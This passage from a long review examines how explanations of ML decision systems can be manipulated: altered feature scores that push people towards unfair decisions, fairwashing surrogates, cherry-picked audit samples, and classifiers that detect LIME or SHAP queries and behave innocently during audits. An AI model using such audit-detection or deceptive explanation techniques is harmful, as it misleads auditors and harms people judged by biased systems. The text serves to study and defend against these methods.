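Li and Yin call the predictors' accuracy reasonable, but it's hard to judge without knowing how often people followed the AI. If participants accepted three recommendations in four, a predictor that ignored the scores could be right 75% of the time by always predicting acceptance. Li and Yin don't report that comparison, so the accuracy figures can't show how much the network had learned about the effect of the scores, which is what a manipulator needs to know. The search might also find scores that exploit mistakes in the network but don't influence real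 people. The tests on new participants are much better evidence on both points.

### Pushing people towards unfair decisions

For the first test, Li and Yin based each target decision on a single attribute of the case. In the reoffending task, for example, the scores were meant to make participants decide that every Black defendant would reoffend and that every white defendant would not. For toxic text, the attribute was the race of the people the text attacked.

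To measure fairness, Li and Yin compared error rates between the groups. In the reoffending task, a false positive is a defendant the participant expected to reoffend who didn't, and a false negative is a defendant the participant expected not to reoffend who did. If participants wrongly predicted reoffending for 45% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend and 30% of the white defendants who didn't, the false positive gap would be 15 percentage points. Li and Yin tested whether each gap was wider among people who saw altered scores than among people who saw SHAP or LIME, adjusting for participants' backgrounds and for the gap in the AI's own recommendations.

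| Task | Decisions the scores favoured | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | High for men, low for women | Wider (p < 0.05) | No significant change reported |
| Reoffending | Yes for Black defendants, no for white ones | Wider (p < 0.05) | No significant change reported |
| Biased text | Yes for Democratic-leaning text, no for Republican-leaning | No significant change reported | Wider (p < 0.01) |
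| Toxic text | Yes if the victims were white, no if they were Black | Marginally wider (p < 0.1) | No significant change reported |

Three of the eight results are significant at the usual 5% level, while chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. So the scores did change people's decisions, and they did so in the task where the predictor was least accurate. The effects are less consistent than Li and Yin imply when they describe people as easily influenced. Pushing readers to call Democratic-leaning text biased and Republican-leaning text fair should cause more false alarms about the first and more missed bias in the second, but only the gap in missed bias (the false negative gap) widened significantly.

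This may be partly due to the measure. The 15 cases are divided between two groups and two correct answers, so a participant's error rate for each group is based on about four cases, and the study could miss a real effect. The paper shows the size of the gaps only in a chart, and a court couldn't judge from the p-values whether the extra unfairness was slight or serious.

### Why similar ratings don't prove that nobody noticed

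After the task, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the participants' own understanding, how well they revealed the AI's decision process, and how useful, easy to follow and satisfying they were. They also rated their trust in the AI. In three of the tasks, ratings from people who saw altered scores did not differ significantly from those of people who saw SHAP or LIME scores. In the toxic text task, people who saw LIME scores trusted the AI more than those who saw altered scores (p < 0.01). Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything wrong with altered explanations.

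That is a stronger claim than the ratings support. A study can fail to find a significant difference because there is none or because it had too few participants to detect it. In the income task, 82 people saw altered scores and 65 saw LIME. If ratings typically vary by about one point from person to person, the 95% margin of error on the difference between those groups is about a third of a point, so even identical average ratings would be consistent with a real drop of 0.3 points.

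To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers have to name a difference small enough to ignore and then show that the data rule out anything larger. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) did this in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, a study of AI advice about shares, when comparing ratings of an AI that tailored its arguments to each person with ratings of one that didn't. They treated differences below 0.4 standard deviations as negligible. Six of the seven ratings passed this test. The seventh, likeability, was lower for the tailored AI. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data couldn't rule out one larger than 0.4. A study that reported only significance would have listed likeability as unchanged too. Rahman and colleagues chose the 0.4 threshold after collecting their data, so their equivalence test is exploratory.

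Li and Yin's participants also had little chance to notice that scores had been altered. Each saw only one kind of score, and the survey didn't ask whether any score looked wrong. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't judge faithfulness without already understanding the model, then reading more carefully would have changed participants' ratings of the altered scores very little.

### Pushing people towards better decisions

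Li and Yin then used the same search to help people. For each case, they now set the target to the answer from a statistical method that combines a person's unaided judgement with the AI's recommendation. In their checks, this combined answer was generally more accurate than the person or the AI alone. They searched for scores that would lead the reader to accept the AI's recommendation when the combined answer agreed with it, and to reject it otherwise.

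In the income, reoffending and biased text tasks, people who saw these scores made significantly more accurate decisions than people who saw SHAP or LIME scores. The difference was not significant for toxic text, where people with SHAP or LIME scores were already right more than 80% of the time. Ratings of the explanations again did not differ significantly. The scores worked as a hidden signal of when to follow the AI, like the highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary tool.

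The comparison has two weaknesses. Li and Yin recruited the people who saw the helpful scores in a separate round, so assignment to those scores or to SHAP or LIME wasn't random, and the statistical adjustments may not remove every difference between the rounds. More importantly, no group saw the AI's recommendation without scores, and no group saw the combined answer itself. The study therefore can't show whether altering the scores works better than telling people the answer that the scores push them towards.

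Yin's group has since tested written reasons instead of scores. For *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked the language model GPT-4 to explain why each feature of a case might have led to the AI's recommendation, using the same income and reoffending tasks. GPT-4 saw the case and the recommendation but not how the AI worked, and the paper states that its reasons need not reflect the AI's real ones. Showing participants all the reasons, or one at a time in random order, didn't significantly improve accuracy. When the researchers used a model of human behaviour to choose which reasons to show, accuracy rose and participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations. This supports the idea that a behaviour model can improve decisions, though the result comes from the same laboratory and isn't a repeat of the experiment with scores.

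### Showing readers the reasons they already accept

A milder form of tailoring keeps the original scores but changes which of them stand out. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on film reviews. Participants judged whether a review was positive or negative with help from an AI, and LIME picked out the ten words that mattered most to the AI's answer. Lai and colleagues trained a small model to predict which of these words a reader would consider relevant, and greyed out the others. If LIME had highlighted "masterpiece" and "this", "masterpiece" would stay in colour and "this" would turn grey.

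In the first study, each participant marked words in ten reviews and got a personal model. Among 118 people, accuracy and acceptance of wrong answers didn't change significantly, though people with selective explanations felt they understood the AI better. The second study, with 161 people, used one model trained on the majority view of an earlier group. On randomly chosen reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and participants accepted 31.5% of the AI's wrong answers instead of 44.4%.

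The gain would be smaller in ordinary use. Half the test reviews were ones the AI had got wrong, while its normal error rate is about 15%. The published figures imply that participants accepted 93.6% of the AI's right answers with ordinary highlights and 95.1% with selective ones. If people behaved the same way at the AI's normal accuracy, they would be right about 88% of the time with ordinary highlights and 91% with selective ones, a gain of three points instead of seven.

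Greying out words helped because the AI often made mistakes by relying on words that people thought irrelevant. In reviews that the AI misjudged, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. The grey words stayed visible, so a reader could still see that the AI had counted "this" as a sign of a bad review. Removing them would have made the AI look more sensible than it was.

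That choice matters far more in a case like bail. A tool that highlighted only what the law students considered relevant would make race less prominent, which would suit a vendor with a biased model. Lai and colleagues recognise that the right selection depends on the task. They suggest that people auditing a model for bias should mark protected features as relevant, and that engineers looking for errors should see the features they think a model shouldn't use. A judge deciding whether to trust a bail model is doing something close to auditing it, but a designer could easily treat the judge as someone who only wants help with the next case.

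### Can an inaccurate explanation be a good one?

Lai and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether explanations must always be faithful to the model. Some insist on faithfulness when the stakes are high or when engineers need to fix the model, while others argue that an imperfect explanation can still help people work with an AI. Lai and colleagues say that selecting what to show people should help them process information without deceiving them, and that people should keep control over what they see.

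The argument for Li and Yin's helpful scores is that people consult an AI to make good decisions, and many studies have found that they struggle to use ordinary explanations for that. If altered scores lead to fewer wrong decisions about defendants, that may seem more important than accurately describing the random forest that Li and Yin used for this task. The alternatives, LIME and SHAP, aren't fully accurate either, because they only approximate the model.

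However, a reader can't tell helpfully altered scores from harmful ones. Li and Yin used the same network and the same search for both, changing only the target, and participants' ratings did not reliably indicate either. So anyone who accepts helpful alterations has to trust whoever sets the target. The target will also sometimes be wrong. When the combined answer is mistaken, faithful scores might let an attentive person catch the error, while altered scores push that person away from the right answer.

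People can also act on an explanation after the decision it comes with. A loan applicant might change jobs because the scores showed her occupation counting against her, and a defendant might base an appeal on them. Li and Yin measured whether participants decided each case correctly, but not whether they could predict what the AI would do in another case. There is little reason to think they could, since the scores were computed without looking inside the AI.

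The hardest objection to answer seems to be that anyone who can compute the target has an honest option, which is to show it to the reader or warn that the AI is often wrong on cases like this one. Altered scores would be worth considering only if people ignored a plain warning but followed one disguised as scores. Neither Li and Yin's experiment nor the follow-up with GPT-4 tested this. Even then, the scores would be more accurately called advice than an explanation. Lai and colleagues' greyed-out words are easier to defend, because the reader can still see LIME's results.

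### One predictor for everyone

Li and Yin's predictor models a population. Its inputs describe the case, the recommendation and the scores, but not the person, so everyone who sees a given case gets the same altered scores. That probably weakens their effect, because a single predictor has to average over people who respond differently. Li, Lu and Yin's earlier *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) found that AI assistance nudges people with different cognitive styles in different ways.

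*Rules or Weights?*, a 2026 paper on how people understand explanations, describes how Ma and colleagues modelled individual users by training a personalised decision tree on their choices. In Lai and colleagues' two studies, only the shared model improved accuracy, not the personal ones. The choice of reviews explains this difference at least as well as the type of model does, because the shared model didn't improve accuracy either when they tried it on the 20 reviews from the first study.

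No one seems to have published a direct replication of Li and Yin's experiment, or a version that computes feature scores from a model of each reader. The nearest evidence from 2026 concerns AI systems that argue in words. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that persuasive explanations of wrong answers kept nearly as much trust as honest explanations of right ones, even though the explanations weren't tailored to the individual.

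Rahman and colleagues did tailor arguments to the individual. Their 240 participants ranked three shares, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and then ranked them again. For half the participants, the AI used the same evidence but fitted its arguments to their personal circumstances and values. In that half, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and the tailored group moved further towards the AI's ranking. However, tailoring made no detectable difference to how likely participants said they were to invest in each share, so the effect may not extend to how people would invest.

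Rahman and colleagues' participants recognised that the AI was using information about them. They also felt more influenced by it, giving an average rating of 5.20 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.46 without tailoring, but they still changed their rankings. Li and Yin didn't ask their participants how influenced they felt, so some of them might also have reported feeling influenced.

Li and Yin urge organisations to protect records of how people use AI, because a manipulator needs those records to train a predictor. A predictor tailored to one person would need many of that person's decisions, but someone who uses these systems at work could supply them. A loan officer who decides 15 applications a day would produce 630 examples, the number used to train the toxic text predictor, in 42 working days.

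## Fair-looking stand-ins for unfair models

An auditor who judges models by a published formula is much easier to predict than law students reading a bail summary. Suppose the auditor compares how often a lender's model approves loans for men and for women. If the model would fail this test, the lender can present a surrogate that agrees with the model about most applicants but approves men and women at more similar rates. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) call this fairwashing and define it as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values.

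Most of this research uses demographic parity, which holds when a model gives the favourable output to two groups at the same rate. The difference between the two rates is the model's gap. In a made-up example, 800 men and 200 women apply for loans.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 480 (60%) | 60 (30%) |
| Surrogate approves | 476 (59.5%) | 98 (49%) |
| Model and surrogate agree | 792 (99%) | 158 (79%) |

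The surrogate agrees with the model on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%, but its approval gap is 10.5 percentage points, compared with the model's 30. So few disagreements can hide much of the gap because women are a small share of the applicants. Raising their approval rate by 19 points takes a net change of only 38 decisions. In general, when a surrogate narrows the gap by changing outputs only in the smaller group, its fidelity falls by the reduction in the gap multiplied by that group's share of the population.

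### Searching for rules that are close and fair

Aïvodji and colleagues distinguish two ways to make an unfair model look fair. In model rationalization, the company explains the whole black box with a readable surrogate that scores better on a chosen fairness measure. In outcome rationalization, it explains a single decision with a surrogate that gives the same output as the black box for that person but scores better on fairness among similar people. A lender might use the first to respond to a lawsuit by a group of women, and the second to respond to one woman's complaint.

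Their method, LaundryML, searches for rule lists, which try a series of if-then rules in order and use a default output if none applies. It looks for a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK

Disagreement is 1 minus the list's fidelity, unfairness is the gap, and K is the number of rules. The company chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule, and β, the weight on fairness. After finding the best list, LaundryML searches again without one of the conditions that list uses. Repeating this produces many lists, and the company can pick the most convenient. The bail summary had to avoid mentioning race, whereas LaundryML only penalizes unequal outcomes.

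Aïvodji and colleagues tested the method on census records, where the model predicts who earns over $50,000, and on Florida criminal records, where it predicts who will reoffend. In each case they trained a random forest as the black box and fitted rule lists to its outputs for a separate "suing group", which represents people who demand an explanation. They ran 12 settings with 50 lists each. They chose the list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the black box's gap.

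| | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Protected feature | Gender | Race |
| Black box's gap | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Surrogate's gap | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Surrogate's fidelity | 90.8% | 74.8% |

An auditor might well reject the second surrogate, which differs from the model on one decision in four. Most of that disagreement wasn't needed to make the model look fair. Cutting the gap by 9 points requires changing at most 4.5% of outputs, because the changes can all be made in the smaller group, which is at most half the population. The other 20 points or so probably arise because a short rule list imitates a random forest poorly.

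Aïvodji and colleagues also ran FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. Gender ranked second for the income model but last for its surrogate. In the reoffending task, race fell from fifth for the model to thirteenth for its surrogate. An auditor who ran FairML only on the surrogate would get a reassuring result, even though the surrogate doesn't make the decisions.

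The outcome rationalization experiment covered 2,634 women and 285 Black defendants who had received the unfavourable output and whose surrounding group showed a gap above 0.05. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a rule list for each of them that gave the same output as the black box. The gap was zero for the women's lists and at most half the black box's for the defendants' lists. This is easier than it sounds, because each list only has to match the black box for one person. A list with no rules that refuses everyone would match any refusal and have a gap of zero. A complainant would probably want a better reason, but the experiment didn't show the lists to anyone.

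### New complainants and updated models

If a fairwashed surrogate worked only for the people it was fitted to, an auditor could expose it by testing it on others. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tried this on four datasets, with four kinds of black box, three kinds of surrogate and four fairness measures. They set a limit on unfairness and looked for the surrogate with the highest fidelity within it, rather than weighting fairness against fidelity, and repeated this for 300 limits. The results show how much fidelity a company must give up for each reduction in apparent unfairness.

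Surrogates based on logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, could halve the apparent unfairness while keeping fidelity above 92% on the income data, 96% on the bank marketing data, 90% on the credit card default data and 81% on the reoffending data. The fairness limit reduced fidelity only slightly compared with an unrestricted surrogate of the same kind. The credit card result matters least because those black boxes had gaps of only about 1 to 4 points.

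When the researchers tested the same surrogates on people outside the suing group, fidelity and apparent fairness were similar. A few surrogates lost considerable fidelity, but most would have passed. Both groups were random samples of the same dataset, so the result covers new complainants who resemble the old ones. It doesn't show that a surrogate fitted in one state would work in another. In the earlier bail experiments, even an honest summary could lose much of its fidelity when applied to a different state.

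An old fairwashed explanation can still fit after the company updates its model. Aïvodji and colleagues fitted surrogates to one black box and compared them with the other three. In one income example, a surrogate that matched a neural network for 95% of people matched the other models for 93% to 95%. That example involved little fairwashing, because it limited the gap in false positives (people the model wrongly labels high earners) to 0.05, when the neural network's own gap was about 0.06. Transfer also worked in many, but not all, of the other combinations. This is not very surprising, since models trained on the same data to similar accuracy tend to agree about most people.

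Because fidelity was such a poor warning sign, Aïvodji and colleagues proposed measuring how much a company could fairwash a model. The auditor picks a level of fidelity, such as 95%, and finds the largest and smallest gaps that a given type of surrogate can have at that level. If the smallest gap is close to the black box's own, no surrogate of that type can make the model look much fairer than it is. If it is near zero, the company can easily present a fair-looking surrogate. For a neural network, the range was wider on the income data than on the reoffending data, and fairwashing had also been easier on the income data.

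The range measures a company's opportunity to cheat, so it can't show that the company has cheated. But a wide range does mean that a readable model exists which makes nearly the same decisions with a much smaller gap, and an auditor could reasonably ask why the company doesn't use it instead.

### Comparing agreement group by group

In the loan example, overall fidelity is 95%, but it is 99% for men and 79% for women. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test based on this kind of difference, called FRAUD-Detect. The test goes beyond comparing overall agreement by separating the applicants the model approved from those it refused.

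| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Model's approvals that the surrogate also approves | 474 of 480 (98.8%) | 58 of 60 (96.7%) |
| Model's refusals that the surrogate approves | 2 of 320 (0.6%) | 40 of 140 (28.6%) |

The second row shows how the surrogate hides the gap. It turns more than a quarter of the women's refusals into approvals but hardly any of the men's.

FRAUD-Detect combines these rates into a single score. For each group it lists four numbers: the two rates in the table and the two that complete them, such as the 71.4% of women's refusals that the surrogate reproduces. If the men's rates are aᵢ and the women's are bᵢ, the score is

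Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ / bᵢ)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the rates match, and about 0.31 here. The auditor reports fairwashing if the divergence exceeds a threshold; Shamsabadi and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2. Putting the women first would give about 0.87, so the auditor should specify the order of the groups as well as the threshold.

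The test needs no access to the black box. The auditor runs the surrogate on the complainants' data and compares its outputs with the decisions they received. With those decisions and each person's gender, the auditor could skip the surrogate and compute the model's gap directly. In the example, that would reveal the 60% and 30% approval rates. Direct calculation can mislead if most complainants are people the model refused. FRAUD-Detect depends less on who complains because it looks at approvals and refusals separately. But an auditor with a representative set of decisions has little reason to judge the model's fairness by a surrogate.

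### Honest failures and careful cheating

A surrogate can understate unfairness without anyone intending it. Suppose the black box approves a share p of a group, and the surrogate approves a share T of the people the black box approved and a share F of those it refused. The surrogate's approval rate for the group is then pT + (1 − p)F. If T and F are the same for men and women, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

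surrogate's gap = black box's gap × (T − F)

If a surrogate reproduces 90% of the lender's approvals and wrongly approves 10% of its refusals in both groups, then T − F = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The lender's 30-point gap in approval rates would appear in the surrogate as 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, even though the surrogate's author did nothing wrong.

Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that fairwashing can't be eliminated when the black box is unfair. That's a little too strong, because their proof assumes that the surrogate's gap is never larger than the black box's. An imperfect surrogate that makes different errors for each group could have the same gap or a larger one. Still, the formula shows why a smaller gap in the surrogate doesn't prove cheating, and why they look for a difference in error rates instead.

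Honest surrogates can also make different errors for different groups, for example when the smaller group has too few cases to fit well. This makes the threshold hard to choose. For logistic regression surrogates of AdaBoost black boxes, the average score on the reoffending data was 0.101 at what Shamsabadi and colleagues label 5% fairwashing and 0.164 at 50%. On the bank marketing data, the scores were 0.033 and 0.036, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore flag about half of the mildly fairwashed surrogates on the first dataset and miss most of the heavily fairwashed ones on the second.

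A company that knows about the test can search for a surrogate that passes it. To score zero, the surrogate must have the same error rates in both groups, which limits its fidelity. By the formula above, reducing the lender's gap to 10.5 points would require T − F = 0.35, and fidelity could then be at most about 70%, compared with 95% for the cruder surrogate. A careful manipulator would stop between these extremes, making the groups' error rates just similar enough to pass.

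Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this by searching for the smallest gap a surrogate could show while keeping its score under the threshold. For an AdaBoost model with a gap of 0.214 on the reoffending data, a threshold of 0.2 let through a surrogate with no gap. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the smallest possible gap to 0.107. They call the detector robust on this evidence, but the company could still hide half the unfairness at the 0.1 threshold, which is already low enough to flag many surrogates that do very little fairwashing.

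### Choosing whom the auditor sees

Fairwashing through a surrogate misrepresents how a model behaves. A company can also manipulate the fairness statistic without offering any explanation, by choosing which decisions the auditor sees, giving the auditor different answers from those it gives everyone else, or changing the model after the audit. Much recent research on audits concerns these attacks. A more faithful explanation wouldn't stop them, because the false evidence is in the decisions themselves.

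Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, study a company that chooses which records to submit. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio, the lower group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the higher group's, and often requires at least 0.8. The made-up lender's model scores 30/60, or 0.5. (Its surrogate would score 0.82 and pass.)

An honest sample of 80 men and 20 women should contain about 48 approved men and 6 approved women. If the lender instead submits a sample of real records with 45 approved men and 9 approved women, the approval rates are 56.25% and 45%, and the ratio of women's to men's is exactly 0.8. About 11% of honest samples of this size would contain nine or more approved women by chance, so the auditor has little reason for suspicion. In a sample ten times as large, the same rates would mean 90 approved women, and fewer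 than one honest sample in 100,000 would contain that many.

Lafargue and colleagues built samples like this for seven datasets and checked them with seven statistical tests that compare a sample with the full data. They selected real records and also tried altering people's details, but the tests easily detected the altered records because they resembled nobody in the original data. The table shows the highest ratio that any method reached without failing a test.

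| Data | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A company could reach a ratio of 0.8 undetected on three of the seven. Two of those had true ratios not far below 0.8. In the third, bank account fraud, only about 1% of cases are positive, so changing a few records shifts the ratio a lot. On the other four, the tests stopped the company from passing but often let the model look somewhat fairer than it was.

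These figures assume that the company knows the tests and can keep drawing samples until one passes. Running more tests leaves less room for manipulation but raises more false alarms. Each of the seven tests rejects about 5% of honest samples, so together they could reject up to 35%. Lafargue and colleagues recommend larger samples and advise auditors not to let the company choose the samples freely. A supervisor with access to all the data can compute the true ratio, and would need the tests only to decide whether the company had tried to deceive the auditor.

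### What the auditor already knows

A company that can recognise an auditor's questions can answer them with a fairer model than the one its customers use. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit. They also cite criticism of a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which behaved differently before and during the audit. Such differences needn't be deliberate, but they show that an auditor can't assume the model under test is the one in use.

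Their defence relies on a prior, the set of models that the auditor would find believable for the task. If the company's answers don't fit any model in the set, the auditor treats them as manipulated. This fails if the company knows the set, because it can choose a fair model from the set and answer as that model would. The set must contain at least one fair model, since otherwise the auditor would know that the company was unfair before asking anything. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that FRAUD-Detect has the same weakness, because the company knows which decisions the auditor will check its surrogate against.

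One proposed defense is for auditors to privately collect cases with known correct answers and reject a company that gets too many wrong. For a content moderation system, these might include posts that should clearly be allowed. A company that doesn't know the auditor's labels can only try to appear fair by changing as few of its own answers as possible. If those changes turn correct answers into wrong ones, they bring the company closer to being rejected.

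The auditor's chance of detecting a fair-looking stand-in depends on how far the auditor's correct answers are from meeting the fairness measure (δ), relative to the error the auditor will tolerate (τ). Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that, if every believable model is equally likely, this chance rises with δ/τ, from zero when δ is 0 to certainty when δ reaches τ.

This defence is weakest where the model's bias has least basis in the facts. If men and women in the auditor's data are equally creditworthy but the lender's model approves fewer women, making its answers fair tends to make them more accurate, so the manipulation passes. Correct answers can also be hard to get. For example, a court can see whether defendants fail to appear only if it releases them.

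Even truthful answers say little about a model the company installs later. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that must keep its decisions the same for everyone the auditor checked but can change any others. If N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of people audited, and s is the size of the larger group, the company can increase the gap by at least

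(N − B) / s

If a certified model approves half of 500 men and half of 500 women, the company could widen the gap in approval rates by approving the 250 men it refused and refusing the 250 women it approved, so N is 500. The gap could grow from zero to 80 percentage points after an audit of 100 people, and to 20 points after an audit of 400. Ruling out any increase would take an audit of 500 well-chosen people.

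This worst case assumes that the company wants the largest possible gap and can use a model flexible enough to memorise every audited case. When Verma and colleagues tried it with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the formula allows, and larger audits reduced the growth without eliminating it. They also cite an earlier proof that, against sufficiently flexible models, no method of choosing questions beats picking them at random. The formula also assumes that the auditor never returns. An auditor who collected the decisions customers received after the audit and compared them with the certified model's outputs would leave the company much less freedom.

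## Biased classifiers that look fair to LIME and SHAP

An auditor who distrusts a company's surrogate can run a standard explanation tool on the model instead. LIME and SHAP are obvious choices because they only need to send inputs to the model and read its outputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that the company can still control the explanation, which the auditor would expect to be neutral because the company neither wrote nor runs the tool. The company deploys a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) that discriminates in real cases but follows an innocuous rule when the tool queries it.

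### How the two tools score features

Both tools create many variations of a case, record the model's output for each, and fit a linear model whose weights become the feature scores. In the form that Slack and colleagues give, the tool looks for the linear model g with the lowest value of

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π_x(x′) + Ω(g)

In this formula, f is the black box, x is the original case, and the sum runs over its variations x′. The squared term measures how badly g predicts the black box's output for a variation, π_x(x′) is that variation's weight, and Ω(g) penalizes g's complexity.

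LIME adds random noise to the features, gives more weight to variations close to the original, and adds a complexity penalty for each feature whose score isn't zero. SHAP has no such penalty. It creates variations by keeping some of the case's features and replacing the rest with values from reference data, such as the records of other defendants. It weights these variations so that the scores equal Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among the players who earned it together.

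In a made-up example, a bail model uses only race and court record and outputs a risk between 0 and 1. SHAP compares a defendant with one reference person.

| Race | Court record | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's | Defendant's | 0.8 |
| Reference person's | Defendant's | 0.6 |
| Defendant's | Reference person's | 0.5 |
| Reference person's | Reference person's | 0.2 |

Switching from the reference person's race to the defendant's raises the output by 0.2 if the court record is the defendant's, and by 0.3 if it is the reference person's. Race scores the average of the two, 0.25. The court record scores 0.35 by the same method. The two scores add up to 0.6, the difference between the two people's outputs. SHAP's scores always add up this way, a property called local accuracy. The scores also depend on which reference people the tool uses.

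### One rule for real cases and another for artificial ones

Many of the variations that LIME and SHAP generate are off-distribution. LIME's noise can give a defendant an impossible age or a fractional number of arrests. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives an example in which SHAP keeps the size of a large house but takes its price from the reference data, which can create a large house with a very low price.

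When Slack and colleagues plotted the records of Florida defendants alongside LIME's variations of them, the two sets were clearly different. A classifier can use that difference to detect when an explanation tool is querying it. The "dieselgate" in Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's title refers to the Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

Suppose a bail classifier labels every Black defendant risky and everyone else not risky. A disguised version does the same for real defendants, but for artificial ones it bases the label on whether the court's file number is odd. The table shows both versions' outputs for four variations of a case, where 1 means "risky". Each variation also has some other detail that marks it as artificial.

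| Variation | Openly biased version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| Black, odd file number | 1 | 1 |
| Black, even file number | 1 | 0 |
| White, odd file number | 0 | 1 |
| White, even file number | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted weight for race | 1 | 0 |
| Fitted weight for file number | 0 | 1 |

The file number is a decoy. It gets all the credit for decisions that, for real defendants, depend entirely on race.

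### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues used three datasets to test classifiers that based every decision about a real case on one protected feature. The COMPAS dataset, named after a risk assessment used in some US courts, covers 6,172 Florida defendants. Its classifier labelled Black defendants high-risk and everyone else low-risk. For Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 US communities, the classifier predicted violent crime from the share of white residents. For German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, it labelled men good customers and women bad ones.

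The disguised classifiers used one or two decoy features on artificial inputs. The first three rows of results show how often the protected feature was no longer the top-scoring feature. The last two rows show how often the disguised classifier gave the same output as the original biased one on real cases.

| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected feature | Race | Share of white residents | Gender |
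| LIME, one decoy | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP, one decoy | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP, two decoys | 67% | 71% | Not tested |
| Same real decisions, version built for LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same real decisions, version built for SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a score of −0.42 and the decoy a score of 0 when it explained the openly biased classifier. When it explained the disguised classifier, it gave race a score of 0 and the decoy a score of 0.42.

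SHAP was harder to mislead, partly because of local accuracy. With two decoys, the innocent rule depended on their combination, so neither was clearly the most informative feature. SHAP then had to spread the credit over several features, and it ranked race first more often. Even with one decoy, it ranked race first for 16% of COMPAS defendants. An auditor who read ten SHAP explanations chosen at random would have about an 83% chance of seeing race ranked first at least once. The disguise would therefore work better against a defendant who challenged a single decision than against an auditor who examined the whole system.

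Hiding the bias from SHAP also changed real decisions. SHAP's variations look more like real cases than LIME's do, so the classifier sometimes misclassified a real case as artificial and applied the innocent rule. In Communities and Crime, that rule followed a decoy feature, a random 0 or 1 that would agree with the biased rule about half the time. 25% of decisions changed, which suggests that the classifier treated about half the real communities as artificial.

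How many of the original decisions a disguised classifier keeps may depend on the set-up. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, reran the same kind of attack with slightly different SHAP settings. Their disguised classifiers kept 97% to 99% of the original decisions on Communities and Crime, but only 83% on German Credit.

The decoys for COMPAS and Communities and Crime were random numbers that the researchers added to the data. A real auditor would probably ask why a meaningless number decides who is high-risk. The German Credit decoy, loan payments as a share of the applicant's income, is more worrying because it was already in the data and most people would expect a lender to consider it. A company can likewise choose a decoy that its audience already thinks is a good reason.

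The company has to anticipate which tool the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues found that classifiers built to mislead LIME didn't work against SHAP, while those built to mislead SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing how LIME weights nearby variations made no difference to the deception, nor did using 5 or 15 groups of reference cases for SHAP when the attacker had prepared for 10.

### Accurate about the wrong inputs

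In the file-number example, the linear model perfectly predicts the disguised classifier's output for every variation the tool tested. Its zero weight for race correctly describes how the classifier treats artificial defendants. The auditor wrongly assumes that the classifier treats real defendants the same way. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it states which inputs it covers.

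In Lakkaraju and Bastani's two-feature example, the misleading summary matched the black box on every case that occurs and was wrong only on cases that don't. Here the explanations match the classifier on inputs that don't occur in practice but misrepresent how it treats real cases.

A simple check is to use the linear model to predict the classifier's outputs for real cases. With a random decoy, the linear model would be right only about half the time. An auditor could also change only the race in a real COMPAS defendant's record. The altered record would usually still look real, so the classifier would probably apply its biased rule and change its output. This would be harder in Communities and Crime, because a community's racial shares must add up to 100%. Changing one share without the others produces a community that cannot exist, which the classifier could detect.

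### Making the variations more realistic

If the classifier can't tell the tool's variations from real cases, it has to use its biased rule on both. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) replaced LIME's random noise with a neural network trained to generate realistic records, and filtered out the least convincing records. They tested this method against an attacker who had prepared the classifier for ordinary LIME and against one who had prepared it using the new generator. The table shows how often the protected feature ranked first.

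| | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Realistic variations, attacker prepared for ordinary LIME | 99.9% | 60.8% | 7.0% |
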